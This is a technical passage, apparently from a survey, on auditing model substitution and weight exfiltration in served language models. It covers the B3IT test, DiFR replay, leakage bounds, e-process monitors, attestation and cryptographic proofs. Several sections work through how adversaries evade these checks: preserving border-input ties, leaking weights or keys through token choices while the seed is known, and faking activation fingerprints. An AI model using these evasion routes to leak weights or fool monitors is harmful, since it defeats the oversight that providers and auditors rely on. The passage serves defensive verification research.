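Their first theorem gives the miss rate of the best test with false-alarm rate α. For large n and small ε, it is approximately

β ≈ Φ(z − √n × ε × SNR(h)).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 5%, z is 1.645. Reducing β to 5% as well requires √n × ε × SNR to equal 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29. If ε × SNR is 0.1, then

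n = (3.29/0.1)² ≈ 1,082.

This is the same problem as telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 55% of the time, which took about 1,080 tosses. The coin's shift of 0.05 is a tenth of its standard deviation of 0.5. In the running example, where the shift is from 50% to 52%, the shift is 0.04 standard deviations and the formula gives about 6,800 requests, as before.

### Why tied tokens are so sensitive

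The auditor can't choose h or ε, but it can choose the prompt and often the temperature. A language model gives each token a score, called a logit. It divides the logits by the temperature τ and converts the results into probabilities, so that token i has a probability proportional to e^(zᵢ/τ). Chauvin and colleagues show that the signal-to-noise ratio then takes a simpler form, which amounts to

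SNR²(h) = Var(v)/τ².

Here vᵢ is the rate at which token i's logit changes as the weights move in direction h, and the variance is over tokens drawn from the model's distribution.

Lowering the temperature shrinks τ², which raises the ratio, but it also concentrates the distribution on the most probable token. If one token has the highest logit, the variance falls exponentially and the ratio goes to zero. If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, they stay equally likely at any temperature, so the variance settles at a fixed value and the ratio goes to infinity, provided the change in weights doesn't move all the tied logits equally. Chauvin and colleagues call this a phase transition and the prompts that produce ties *border inputs*.

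The effect is easiest to see with only two plausible tokens. Suppose a change in the weights alters the difference between their logits by 0.001. The formula gives these numbers of requests for error rates of 5%:

| Temperature | Logits tied before the change | Logits 0.1 apart before the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 million | 43 million |
| 0.1 | 430,000 | 550,000 |
| 0.01 | 4,300 | 24 million |
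| 0.001 | 43 | more than 10⁴⁴ |

At a temperature of 0.001, the tiny change shifts the split between the tied tokens from even to about 73% to 27%, which a few dozen requests can reveal. If the logits are 0.1 apart, the model gives the same token every time, before and after the change.

### Limits of the theorem

The miss-rate formula is asymptotic. In the theorem, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as n grows, so for any particular audit the formula is an approximation with no stated error. It can give impossible results in extreme cases. For the tied tokens at a temperature of 0.0001, it gives the number of requests needed as less than one half.

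The theorem is also local, meaning it covers only small changes to one set of weights. It doesn't cover substituting a smaller model, which no ε and h can describe, or sending 10% of requests elsewhere, which leaves the original weights unchanged. Large changes are often easier to detect, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Because the analysis covers only the first token, it provides no guarantee about a change that appears later in the answer.

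The most serious limitation for security is that an attacker can choose a direction h that the theorem doesn't cover. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the ratio goes to infinity at a border input for "almost every" direction, which means it does so with probability one if the direction is drawn at random. The exceptions are the directions that move all the tied logits by the same amount. With two tied tokens, this condition is a single equation, so in a model with 7 billion weights, the directions that satisfy it form a space of at least 6,999,999,999 dimensions.

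An attacker who knows the border inputs could fine-tune the model with an added penalty for breaking the ties. Each border input with two tied tokens adds only one equation, so a list of five barely restricts the attacker. Keeping the list secret would help if the attacker can't recognize the audit or find the border inputs by searching its own copy of the model. Chauvin and colleagues don't claim to handle such an attacker. Their formal setup has two sets of weights and no opponent who responds to the test.

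### The B3IT test

Chauvin and colleagues turned the theory into a test called B3IT, short for Black-Box Border Input Tracking. The auditor first sends very short prompts, usually one token long, three times each at temperature zero. Any prompt that produces more than one distinct answer is a border input. If two tokens are tied, three tries will produce both with probability 3/4. The auditor then samples each chosen border input 50 times to record which tokens it produces. Later, the auditor samples the same prompts again and checks whether the set of tokens has changed.

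In the idealized version, the model picks each of k tied tokens with equal probability, and the auditor flags any token that appears in one set of samples but not in the other. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, with n₁ reference samples and n₂ new ones, the false-alarm rate for one prompt is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

Unlike the theorem about small changes, this bound holds for any number of samples. For a two-way tie with 50 reference samples and three new ones, the bound is 25%, because an unchanged model gives the same token all three times a quarter of the time. If the auditor checks five such prompts and flags any mismatch, an honest provider fails 76% of the time. Taking ten new samples per prompt would reduce that failure rate to about 1%.

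Misses are negligible by comparison. If a change breaks the tie so that only one token remains, the auditor misses it only when all 50 reference samples were that token. Chauvin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for this case, so no test can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor.

Their experiments use a more forgiving rule than the idealized test. For each prompt, they compute the total variation distance between the reference samples and the new ones, then average over the prompts. If each prompt has an even two-way tie and three new samples, this average is about 0.25 for an unchanged model and about 0.5 for one in which every tie has broken.

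The experiments also differ from the theory in the source of the ties. Logits are real numbers, so exact ties should almost never occur, but Chauvin and colleagues found many and attribute them to rounding and numerical noise. At a temperature of exactly zero, the different answers come from this noise rather than from sampling. Many services also behaved differently at zero than the low-temperature limit predicts, possibly because providers treat zero as a special case. The theorem explains why a nearly tied prompt is sensitive, but it doesn't establish how B3IT performs under these conditions. A change in hardware or server load might also break a tie, even if the model has not been altered.

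Comparisons between hosts suggest that border inputs depend heavily on the serving setup. If a prompt was a border input at one provider, its odds of being one at another provider of the same model were only 2.4 times those of other prompts, compared with 1.07 times for different models. In one search, Chauvin and colleagues found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service, but none on Amazon's after about 15,000 requests. The auditor in the running example therefore can't expect an honest provider to reproduce border inputs found on the auditor's own copy of the weights, and B3IT is better suited to comparing a service with its own past behavior.

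### Results on altered models

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They altered each model by fine-tuning it for one to 4,096 steps, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. To imitate a busy server, they mixed the audit requests with simulated traffic. For each model, they found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs among 20,000 candidate prompts.

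B3IT worked better with five prompts sampled ten times each than with one prompt sampled 50 times. The final configuration used 15 requests per test, with three samples from each of five prompts. Its AUC, averaged over all models and alterations, was 0.90, and a year of hourly tests cost $2.20 at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing black-box method, a version of *Model Equality Testing*, reached an AUC of 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 for models fine-tuned for a single step on a single example.

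These results are impressive for a test that costs so little to run, and they show that ordinary small edits tend to break ties. But the AUC doesn't specify a false-alarm rate, and at an α of 1%, a year of hourly tests would produce about 88 false alarms for an unchanged model. The alterations came from standard training and random damage, and none was designed to preserve the border inputs.

### Results on 131 live endpoints

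Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider), covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised this to 76%, and including endpoints that answer only after some reasoning raised it to 78%. About 69% had the five border inputs that the standard configuration uses. The sample favoured cheap services because it excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens.

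This search measured only whether the test is possible. The monitoring took place earlier, on a different set of 93 endpoints, 53 of which had at least one border input. For 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues took three samples of up to five prompts per endpoint each day. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight of the 53 endpoints met this condition.

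One of the eight has a documented explanation. The host Together AI announced on January 29, 2026 that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Two others, at other hosts, involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI also replaced that month. Nobody outside the providers knows what happened at the remaining five, or how many changes the test missed, so the study doesn't yield an error rate.

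The four-day rule guards against the false alarms that three samples per prompt would otherwise cause, but it also makes partial substitution hard to detect. If a provider began sending a random 10% of requests to a cheaper model, at least one of the 15 answers collected each day would come from that model on 79% of days. But these answers would raise the measured distance, on average, from about 0.25 to at most about 0.35, well below the threshold of 0.5.

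## Guarantees for continuous monitoring by replay

The auditor in the running example needed about 6,800 requests because a test on returned text has to find a small shift in a distribution. An auditor who has the reference weights can check each answer much more closely by replay, which means recomputing it on a trusted copy of the reference model and comparing the results. Servers pick tokens at random, so the same prompt normally produces different text each time. Replay removes this variation by reusing the server's random numbers, so the auditor has to allow only for numerical noise.

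### Replaying an answer with the same seed

The random numbers a server uses all follow from a short number called the *seed*, and anyone who knows the seed can regenerate them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, build a check on this fact for vLLM, a widely used inference engine. The model gives each token i a logit ℓᵢ. The engine then draws a random offset gᵢ for each token and returns the token with the highest value of

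ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where T is the temperature. The offsets come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes this rule choose each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. The check has four steps:

1. The provider commits to a seed before it generates the answer, or the customer sets the seed in the request. Otherwise the provider could search afterwards for a seed that makes its answer look right.
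2. The server generates the answer, and the verifier records the prompt, the answer and the seed.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the trusted copy in a single pass. This gives the logits at every position, based on the provider's own earlier tokens.
4. The verifier regenerates the offsets, works out which token the rule prescribes at each position, and scores every mismatch.

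Because step 3 uses the provider's own tokens, one mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. Processing finished text in a single pass is also typically three to five times as fast as generating new text.

The score measures how far the served token falls below the token the rule prescribes. Suppose the trusted copy gives "red" a logit of 5.0 and "blue" a logit of 4.6, and the seed gives them offsets of 0.3 and 0.9. At temperature 1 the sums are 5.3 and 5.5, so the rule prescribes "blue". If the server returned "red", the score is the difference between the sums, 0.2.

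### Why honest hardware produces mismatches

Rounding differences between honest machines can change a token only when two tokens are nearly tied. In replay, this means that their sums, including the offsets, are nearly equal. For example, a shift of 0.01 can reverse a lead of 0.005 but not one of 0.2.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often this happens on four open-weight models and found that 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed from the replay and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch. An auditor who demanded an exact match would therefore reject a large share of honest answers. The auditor can learn much more from the size of the leading token's lead. Roughly 10% to 40% of tokens mismatched at the closest ties, compared with fewer than 0.1% where the lead was largest.

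### What DiFR detects

Karvonen and colleagues call the token comparison Token-DiFR. They generated answers to 2,000 prompts with each of three open-weight models. Some setups differed only in chips or serving software, while others contained a deliberate alteration. They capped extreme scores, then averaged the scores for each batch of tokens.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, the AUC for distinguishing a 4-bit copy from honest service was 0.978 with 100 tokens and 0.9993 with 300. When Karvonen and colleagues considered only false-alarm rates below 1%, the AUC fell to 0.79 and 0.977. If they used the standard rescaling, in which guessing scores 0.5, an auditor would catch about 59% of 4-bit batches with 100 tokens and 95% with 300, averaged over that range of false-alarm rates. With 1,000 tokens, the test separated the 4-bit copy from honest service almost perfectly.

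Smaller alterations needed more tokens to detect. Detecting that the model's working memory of the conversation was stored in 8 bits took thousands of tokens, and the averaged score did not reveal a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 even with 10,000. Each batch was drawn at random from hundreds of thousands of tokens. Scores within one answer are probably correlated, so a single 300-token answer may provide less evidence than 300 tokens drawn at random.

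The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test without a seed checks how probable the served tokens are under the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit copy until the average probability matched, which left the test barely better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the copy. At temperature zero the verifier doesn't need a seed, so anyone can already spot-check a host of an open-weight model this way. However, a dishonest host could serve the genuine model for those requests and an altered one for all others.

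Activation-DiFR compares the model's internal activations instead of its tokens. At each position, the provider multiplies its list of activations a by a random matrix P, which compresses thousands of numbers into a few, and sends the result. The verifier does the same with its own activations â and measures the distance

‖Pa − Pâ‖.

Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a small fingerprint of the activations is enough. Activations differ even when the tokens match, which makes the method much more sensitive than comparing tokens. With two output tokens, the AUC for detecting the 4-bit copy was 0.9997 overall and 0.985 when restricted to false-alarm rates below 1%.

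The fingerprints show that somebody ran the right model over the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could generate an answer with a model that needs less compute and then pass it through the genuine one to obtain valid fingerprints. This could save computing time, because by Karvonen and colleagues' figures a pass over finished text is several times faster than generation. They nevertheless argue that the procedure takes as much compute as honest service. An adversary who wants to alter one important answer is unlikely to be deterred by the computation required.

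### A limit on what a compromised server can leak

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses replay to provide a different kind of guarantee, a limit on how much information can leave the server without the verifier noticing. The adversary controls the server and wants to send the model's weights to an outside accomplice through the model's answers.

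The security definition is a game. A referee draws n random bits, which stand for the weights, and gives them to the adversary together with the seed. The adversary returns an answer. If the verifier flags it, the adversary loses. Otherwise an accomplice reads the answer and must name all n bits for the adversary to win. In the version most favourable to the adversary, the accomplice also knows the seed. The verifier is (α, ε)-secure if it flags an honest answer with probability at most α and no adversary wins with probability more than ε above 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of guessing all the bits.

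The bound comes from counting the answers the verifier accepts. If it accepts only S answers for a given prompt and seed, the accomplice can respond in at most S ways, so it names the right bits with probability at most S/2ⁿ. An unflagged answer therefore carries at most log₂ S bits, whatever method the adversary uses. A position with only one acceptable token contributes nothing, and a position with two contributes at most one bit. The count also matters for verifying a model's identity, because a server can't change the token at a position where only one is acceptable without being flagged.

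The general theorem says much less about false alarms. It allows leakage of up to τ bits per token, where τ is the verifier's threshold, and bounds the false-alarm rate for an answer of ℓ tokens by

α ≤ Vˡ × 2^(−ℓτ),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. For this bound to be below 1, τ must exceed log₂ V, or about 16.6 bits for 100,000 tokens. A server with a completely free choice of tokens can't send more than that. At any threshold that restricts leakage, the false-alarm rate therefore has to come from measurements.

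The limit is tighter if the accomplice doesn't know the seed. Suppose a share p of positions has q acceptable tokens and the rest have one. If the adversary also has limited time to search for favourable answers, leakage is at most slightly more than p × log₂ q bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate p at 2% and q at 2, which gives about 0.02 bits. This bound assumes that positions with several acceptable tokens occur independently, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might find prompts that produce more of them. Another of their theorems, for a more restricted adversary, should give a tighter bound, but its printed formula gives 0.86 bits for the same values.

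On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that accepted tokens could carry less than 0.5% of the information that unrestricted tokens could. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Their abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while their list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The rate applies to each token, so if errors were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token at a rate of 0.01%, and more than 99% would at 1%.

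The guarantee requires that the adversary can't tamper with the verifier or its logs, predict which answers the verifier will replay, send data out by another route, or influence the seed. The paper is inconsistent about the seed. Its main threat model lets outside attackers choose seeds, but an appendix rules this out and warns that the guarantees "degrade sharply" if they can.

### Why repeated tests need their own control

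A compromised server can spread its activity over months, so the verifier has to monitor it continuously. But daily audits with a 1% false-alarm rate have a 97% chance of flagging an honest provider within a year, as calculated earlier.

The auditor could lower the daily false-alarm rate, but this requires choosing an end date in advance. Each day's test would also ignore data from earlier days, so an adversary who leaves only slight evidence each day may never be caught. Pooling all the data and repeating an ordinary test after every answer doesn't work either. If an honest provider's mismatch rate exactly equals the tolerated rate, random fluctuations will eventually make it fail a 5% test repeated this way.

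The auditor needs a measure of evidence that accumulates across answers and is unlikely ever to exceed a fixed limit if the provider is honest. Statisticians call such a measure an *e-process*, and the anytime-valid method described below is based on it.

### How the evidence multiplies

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues reduce each answer to seven yes-or-no events. An event occurs if the answer contains a mismatch at a position where the leading token was ahead by at least a given amount. The amounts start at zero, so the first event is any mismatch. Because each answer is treated as one observation, the tokens within it can depend on one another in any way.

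The auditor first measures how often honest answers trigger each event. Of 250 trusted answers, the auditor uses 125 to set the seven amounts and the other 125 to measure the rates. Because an observed rate can be too low by chance, the auditor uses an upper bound q⁺ on each rate, chosen so that all seven bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − γ. With γ at 0.5%, the bound for an event that never occurs in the 125 answers is 5.6%, by a stricter version of the 3/n rule.

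Monitoring then works like a series of bets. For each event, the auditor starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it after every answer by

1 + λ(A − q⁺).

A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The stake λ depends only on earlier answers, and it is zero unless the event has been occurring more often than q⁺. Suppose q⁺ is 20% and the event has occurred in half of the answers so far. The rule for the stake,

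λ = (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 1.875,

makes the factor 2.5 when the event occurs and 0.625 when it doesn't. These are the likelihood ratios for a rate of 50% against one of 20%. If the provider is honest and the true rate is 20%, the factor averages 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If the true rate is 50%, the evidence grows by a factor of about 1.56 for every two answers.

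The auditor averages the evidence for the seven events and raises an alarm when the average M reaches 1/α. With α at 0.5%, the threshold is 200. One event can trigger the alarm alone if its evidence reaches 1,400, which would take about 32 answers in the example.

*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits the probability of a false alarm to α. Suppose the auditor stops as soon as M reaches 1/α, and otherwise stops after some fixed number of answers. For an honest provider, no step increases M on average, so the expected value of M when the auditor stops is at most 1. If M reaches 1/α with probability P, those cases alone contribute at least P/α to the expected value, so P/α ≤ 1 and P ≤ α. The same limit holds for any fixed number of answers, so it also holds for monitoring without an end date.

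The calibration bounds may also be wrong, with probability at most γ. The chance that an honest provider ever triggers an alarm is therefore at most

α + γ = 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%.

The theorem puts no limit on the miss rate. An alteration that never pushes any event's rate above its bound q⁺ has at most a 0.5% chance of ever raising the alarm. With 125 calibration answers, an alteration that causes a previously unseen kind of mismatch in 5% of answers can stay within these bounds. With 1,250 calibration answers and no such mismatch among them, the bound would be about 0.6%, and the auditor would eventually catch the alteration.

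In the running example, suppose the cheaper model is a 4-bit copy and the provider lets the auditor set the seed. Suppose also that replaying one answer flags the copy 95% of the time and the honest model 1% of the time, roughly in line with DiFR's results at 300 tokens. Sending 10% of requests to the copy raises the share of flagged answers from 1% to about 10.4%. An e-process that uses only these flags, with the honest rate already known, would need about 35 answers instead of 6,800.

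### Results on four models

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested their monitor against two adversaries, each using a compromised server to leak data through its answers. The first knows the model and its logits but not the seed, so it can't tell which token the verifier will expect. The second also knows the seed and can calculate the expected token and its lead. The first leaked between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token. The second leaked at three lower rates, about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 bits per token.

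The monitor caught the first adversary in every trial. The table gives the median number of answers this took, and the share of trials in which the monitor caught the second adversary within 250 answers.

| Model | Seed unknown: answers to alarm | Seed known, lowest rate | Seed known, middle rate | Seed known, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
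| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In six of the 12 cases with a known seed, the monitor never raised an alarm. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. In these tests they produced more honest mismatches at wide leads, so the calibrated bounds were higher and the adversary could deviate more without raising an alarm. Four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause. The adversary that knew the seed also leaked more slowly, so the comparison between adversaries cannot separate the two effects.

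At the leak rates the monitor misses, stealing weights would be slow, but an attacker could still extract small secrets. At the highest of these rates on Qwen3-30B-A3B, leaking a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 30 answers, and the monitor detected nothing in 250 answers.

For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied Rinberg and colleagues' token classifier and raised an alarm at the first token it labelled dangerous. This rule flagged 98% to 100% of honest trials and never caught the adversary without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately not specified how to combine evidence across tokens, so the result is evidence against this alarm rule more than against their leakage bound.

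The e-process raised no false alarms, but this adds little to the theorem's guarantee because the 1,000 trials for each setting were all randomly resampled, with replacement, from the same 250 answers. The three replay papers also don't independently confirm one another, since their teams overlap and Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of all three.

### Whether calibration carries over to later traffic

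The 1% guarantee assumes that honest answers will trigger each event no more often than they did during calibration. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues require the model, hardware, serving software and mix of prompts to stay the same as during calibration. They also require a period in which the server is known to be honest. If the adversary was already active during that period, its mismatches become part of the baseline.

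A software change can break the assumption. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that about 99.9% of tokens matched when the provider and verifier both ran vLLM on the same chips, but only about 95% matched when the provider used HuggingFace software. The match rates for the two smaller models they tested hardly changed. If a similar change raised an honest provider's event rate from 20% to 50% in the earlier example, the evidence would grow exactly as it does for a cheating provider, and the monitor would probably raise an alarm within a few dozen answers.

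Ordinary changes in use can have the same effect, because a longer answer has more chances to contain a mismatch. If each token has a 0.1% chance of a wide-lead mismatch, independently of the others, a 200-token answer contains at least one 18% of the time and a 700-token answer 50% of the time. Customers who start asking for longer answers could make an honest provider look compromised. A shift towards shorter answers would leave the bounds too loose, making it easier for an adversary to go undetected.

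The experiment didn't test such shifts, because the calibration and test prompts came from the same dataset and the server handled one request at a time. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and arranged the answers as a tree, in which about 5% of points led to more than one next token. With a Llama model on their own machine, the figure was 0.2%. This suggests that a busy commercial service is noisier, though part of the gap may come from using different models.

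An auditor can calibrate separately for different kinds of prompt, or set the bounds to cover every honest configuration, as in any test of a composite null hypothesis. Wider bounds reduce the test's power. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled several honest setups for Qwen3-30B-A3B, their standard test no longer detected a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, which it had detected when the setups matched.

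Recalibrating after every update preserves more power, but each time the auditor needs another trusted period and takes on a new risk of false alarms. If the auditor starts a new monitor every month with a 1% limit on the chance of a false alarm, the limit for the year is 12%. To keep the yearly limit at 1%, each monthly monitor would need a limit of about 0.08%, which requires more calibration data and more evidence before an alarm.

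## Proofs based on cryptography and trusted hardware

Replay needs a trusted machine that holds the reference weights, and its false-alarm rate depends on how much results vary between machines that run the correct model. A verifier of a cryptographic proof can keep a short commitment to the model instead of the weights. The chance of accepting a false proof can be below one in 10³⁰ if the proof system's assumptions hold and the provider has proved the right statement.

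### Proof by reduction

Nobody has proved that any practical hash function is secure. Cryptographers instead prove that breaking a scheme would be at least as hard as breaking an assumption that many people have tried and failed to break. Such a proof is a *reduction*, a procedure that turns any successful attack on the scheme into one on the assumption.

The simplest example is a commitment to a model. Anchuri and colleagues define *binding* through a game in which the adversary names two different models and wins if both have the same commitment. The commitment is binding if no efficient adversary wins with more than negligible probability. If the commitment is a hash of the weight file, a winning pair is a collision, meaning two different files with the same digest. An adversary's probability of winning is therefore its probability of finding a collision with the same amount of computation.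 For a 256-bit hash function with no structural weakness, computing q digests produces a collision with probability at most about q²/2²⁵⁷. For 2⁸⁰ digests (more than 10²⁴), the bound is about 6 × 10⁻³⁰.

Checking one weight against a plain hash requires the whole file. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing each weight separately, then repeatedly hashing the digests in pairs until one digest, the root, remains. To prove one weight's value, the server sends the weight with the neighbouring digest at each level, and the verifier recomputes the root and compares it with the original. A model with 7 billion weights has 33 levels, so the proof takes about one kilobyte.

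The reduction for a Merkle tree follows the path from the weight to the root. Suppose a server opens the same position first as 0.12 and later as 0.13, and both openings lead to the published root. The two paths start from different values and end at the same digest, so at some level two different inputs produced the same digest, which is a collision.

A binding commitment, like a published digest, doesn't show which model produced an answer. Someone also has to commit to the right model, and Anchuri and colleagues assume this happens correctly at the end of training.

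### Keyed codes and light checksums

A hash detects changes only if the attacker can't replace the published digest. A *message authentication code* removes this requirement by computing a tag from the file and a secret key. An attacker who alters the file without knowing the key has to produce a new valid tag, and guessing a 128-bit tag succeeds once in 2¹²⁸ attempts. The security proof is again a reduction, showing that an attacker who forged tags more often could break the function underlying the authentication code.

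The key for a keyed code has to stay with someone the verifier trusts. A dishonest provider that knows the key can tag any model, so the code protects an honest provider against intruders or faulty memory but doesn't protect customers against a dishonest provider.

RADAR (Li et al., 2021) addresses a similar problem with much less computation. It protects a running network against attackers who flip individual bits of its weights in memory. RADAR divides the weights into groups, stores a two-bit signature for each group, and recomputes the signatures during inference. In tests on an image classifier, it detected 96% of flipped bits on average and added less than 1% to the running time.

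That detection rate was measured against one kind of attack and isn't backed by a security reduction. A two-bit signature has only four possible values, so an attacker who fills a whole group with random weights will match its signature about a quarter of the time. RADAR is a reasonable choice when a full cryptographic check would slow the model too much, but its detection rate doesn't apply to an attacker who designs changes to preserve the signatures.

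### What hardware attestation proves

Attestation connects a digest to a running machine. The details vary between chips, but a complete scheme has these steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a private signing key in each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. The chip computes a digest of the program that it loads into protected memory.
3. The program hashes the model weights as it reads them and creates a new key pair for signing answers.
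4. The chip signs both digests, the new public key and a random number from the verifier.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, compares the digests with approved values, and accepts only answers signed with the new key.

The random number stops the provider from reusing an old statement. The new key ties the answers to the attested machine. Without this key, a provider could obtain a valid statement from one genuine machine and answer customers from another.

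A false answer can pass this check only if someone has forged a signature, found a hash collision, extracted a key from a chip, or exploited a fault in the approved program. Forging a signature or finding a collision would break standard cryptographic assumptions. Preventing key extraction depends on the manufacturer's honesty and engineering, and a dishonest provider has unlimited physical access to its own machines. Catching faults in the program depends on its reviewers. If the approved code can load new weights after computing the digest, the signed statement can be genuine even though the digest no longer matches the weights in use.

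Two large practical advantages of attestation are that the model runs in its usual arithmetic at close to its usual speed, and that the digests can also cover the system prompt, sampling code and serving software. The same hardware can keep data secret, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to improve the security of model weights and users' data.

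Covering the whole configuration matters for safety evaluations. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim about a system *bound* if the system's name still refers to the evaluated configuration. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and withdrew it within four days. The name GPT-4o stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied. A signed digest would have shown that the configuration had changed, but not whether the change was harmful. Ristea and Mavroudis treat attestation and fingerprinting by outsiders as complementary, because they address different threats and require different amounts of cooperation from the provider.

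### How a succinct proof of inference works

A *SNARK* (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. The server produces a file that proves it carried out a stated computation, and the verifier checks the file without repeating the computation. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement for a language model as

y = F(W, x, r),

where y is the answer, W the committed weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that the server did not choose. Sable's proofs cover every generated token, the sampling decisions and the point at which the answer stops. They also cover the prompt, so a provider that adds a hidden instruction can't produce a valid proof for the prompt without it.

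A method for checking matrix products, due to Rūsiņš Freivalds, illustrates how a verifier can check a long computation with little work. Language models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. Suppose a server claims that C = AB. The verifier picks a random vector v and checks whether

Cv = A(Bv).

If C is wrong, C − AB has at least one row that isn't all zeros. Modulo a prime p, the product of that row with v is zero for only one in every p choices of v, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, and checking it takes about 50 million.

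The verifier in this example still has to read all three matrices. Sable avoids this with *sumcheck*, a protocol that reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a polynomial's value at one random point. The server then opens that value from its commitment. The verifier's random choices are derived from a hash of everything the server has sent so far, which makes the proof non-interactive.

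Arithmetic modulo p could let a server cheat by substituting one number for another. Sable uses p = 2,130,706,433, so 5 and 2,130,706,438 count as equal. The intermediate sums in a transformer come close to this limit. For example, adding 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can give about 537 million. Sable therefore includes proven bounds showing that no quantity in the computation wraps around.

Solberg gives the soundness error of the interactive proof as 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 10⁻³¹. This figure relies on the standard idealization that the hash function is perfectly random. In the non-interactive version, a cheating server can retry in private, but even 2⁴⁰ attempts would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁶³. An honest server never fails because the computation is exact.

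### The cost of exactness

This precision requires an exactly defined function, which ordinary floating-point inference doesn't provide because its result can change with the hardware and the batch. Sable replaces the model with an integer version in which the inputs determine every rounding step. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

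The integer version is a different reference model for a verifier. A regulator who certified the original would have to certify the integer version separately, and the provider would have to serve the integer version.

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators, has the same limitation. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that the researchers scored 192 replies generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and none matched the integer model's preferred token at every position. Solberg cites mismatch rates for FlashProve of 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. At 7%, if mismatches were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 times, so finding no full matches in 192 replies is weak evidence that anyone substituted a model. FlashProve also has a policy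 that tolerates some deviations, but it gives correspondingly weaker assurance.

Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to prove answers from closed models running in their normal floating-point form. The single-author preprint reports no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix computation, so the false-alarm rate is again an empirical measurement. Song also notes that the argument for why the proofs hide the weights is partly unfinished.

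### What proofs of inference cost

Proving times have fallen quickly. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, another earlier system, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens of the same model.

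The table gives the main figures for three systems. Anchuri and colleagues measured the zkLLM figures on their own hardware, except for the proof size, which they took from the zkLLM paper. The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
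|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s per inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 s on one CPU core |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | about 110 tokens per second | 18.78 MB | 17 s on 24 CPU threads |

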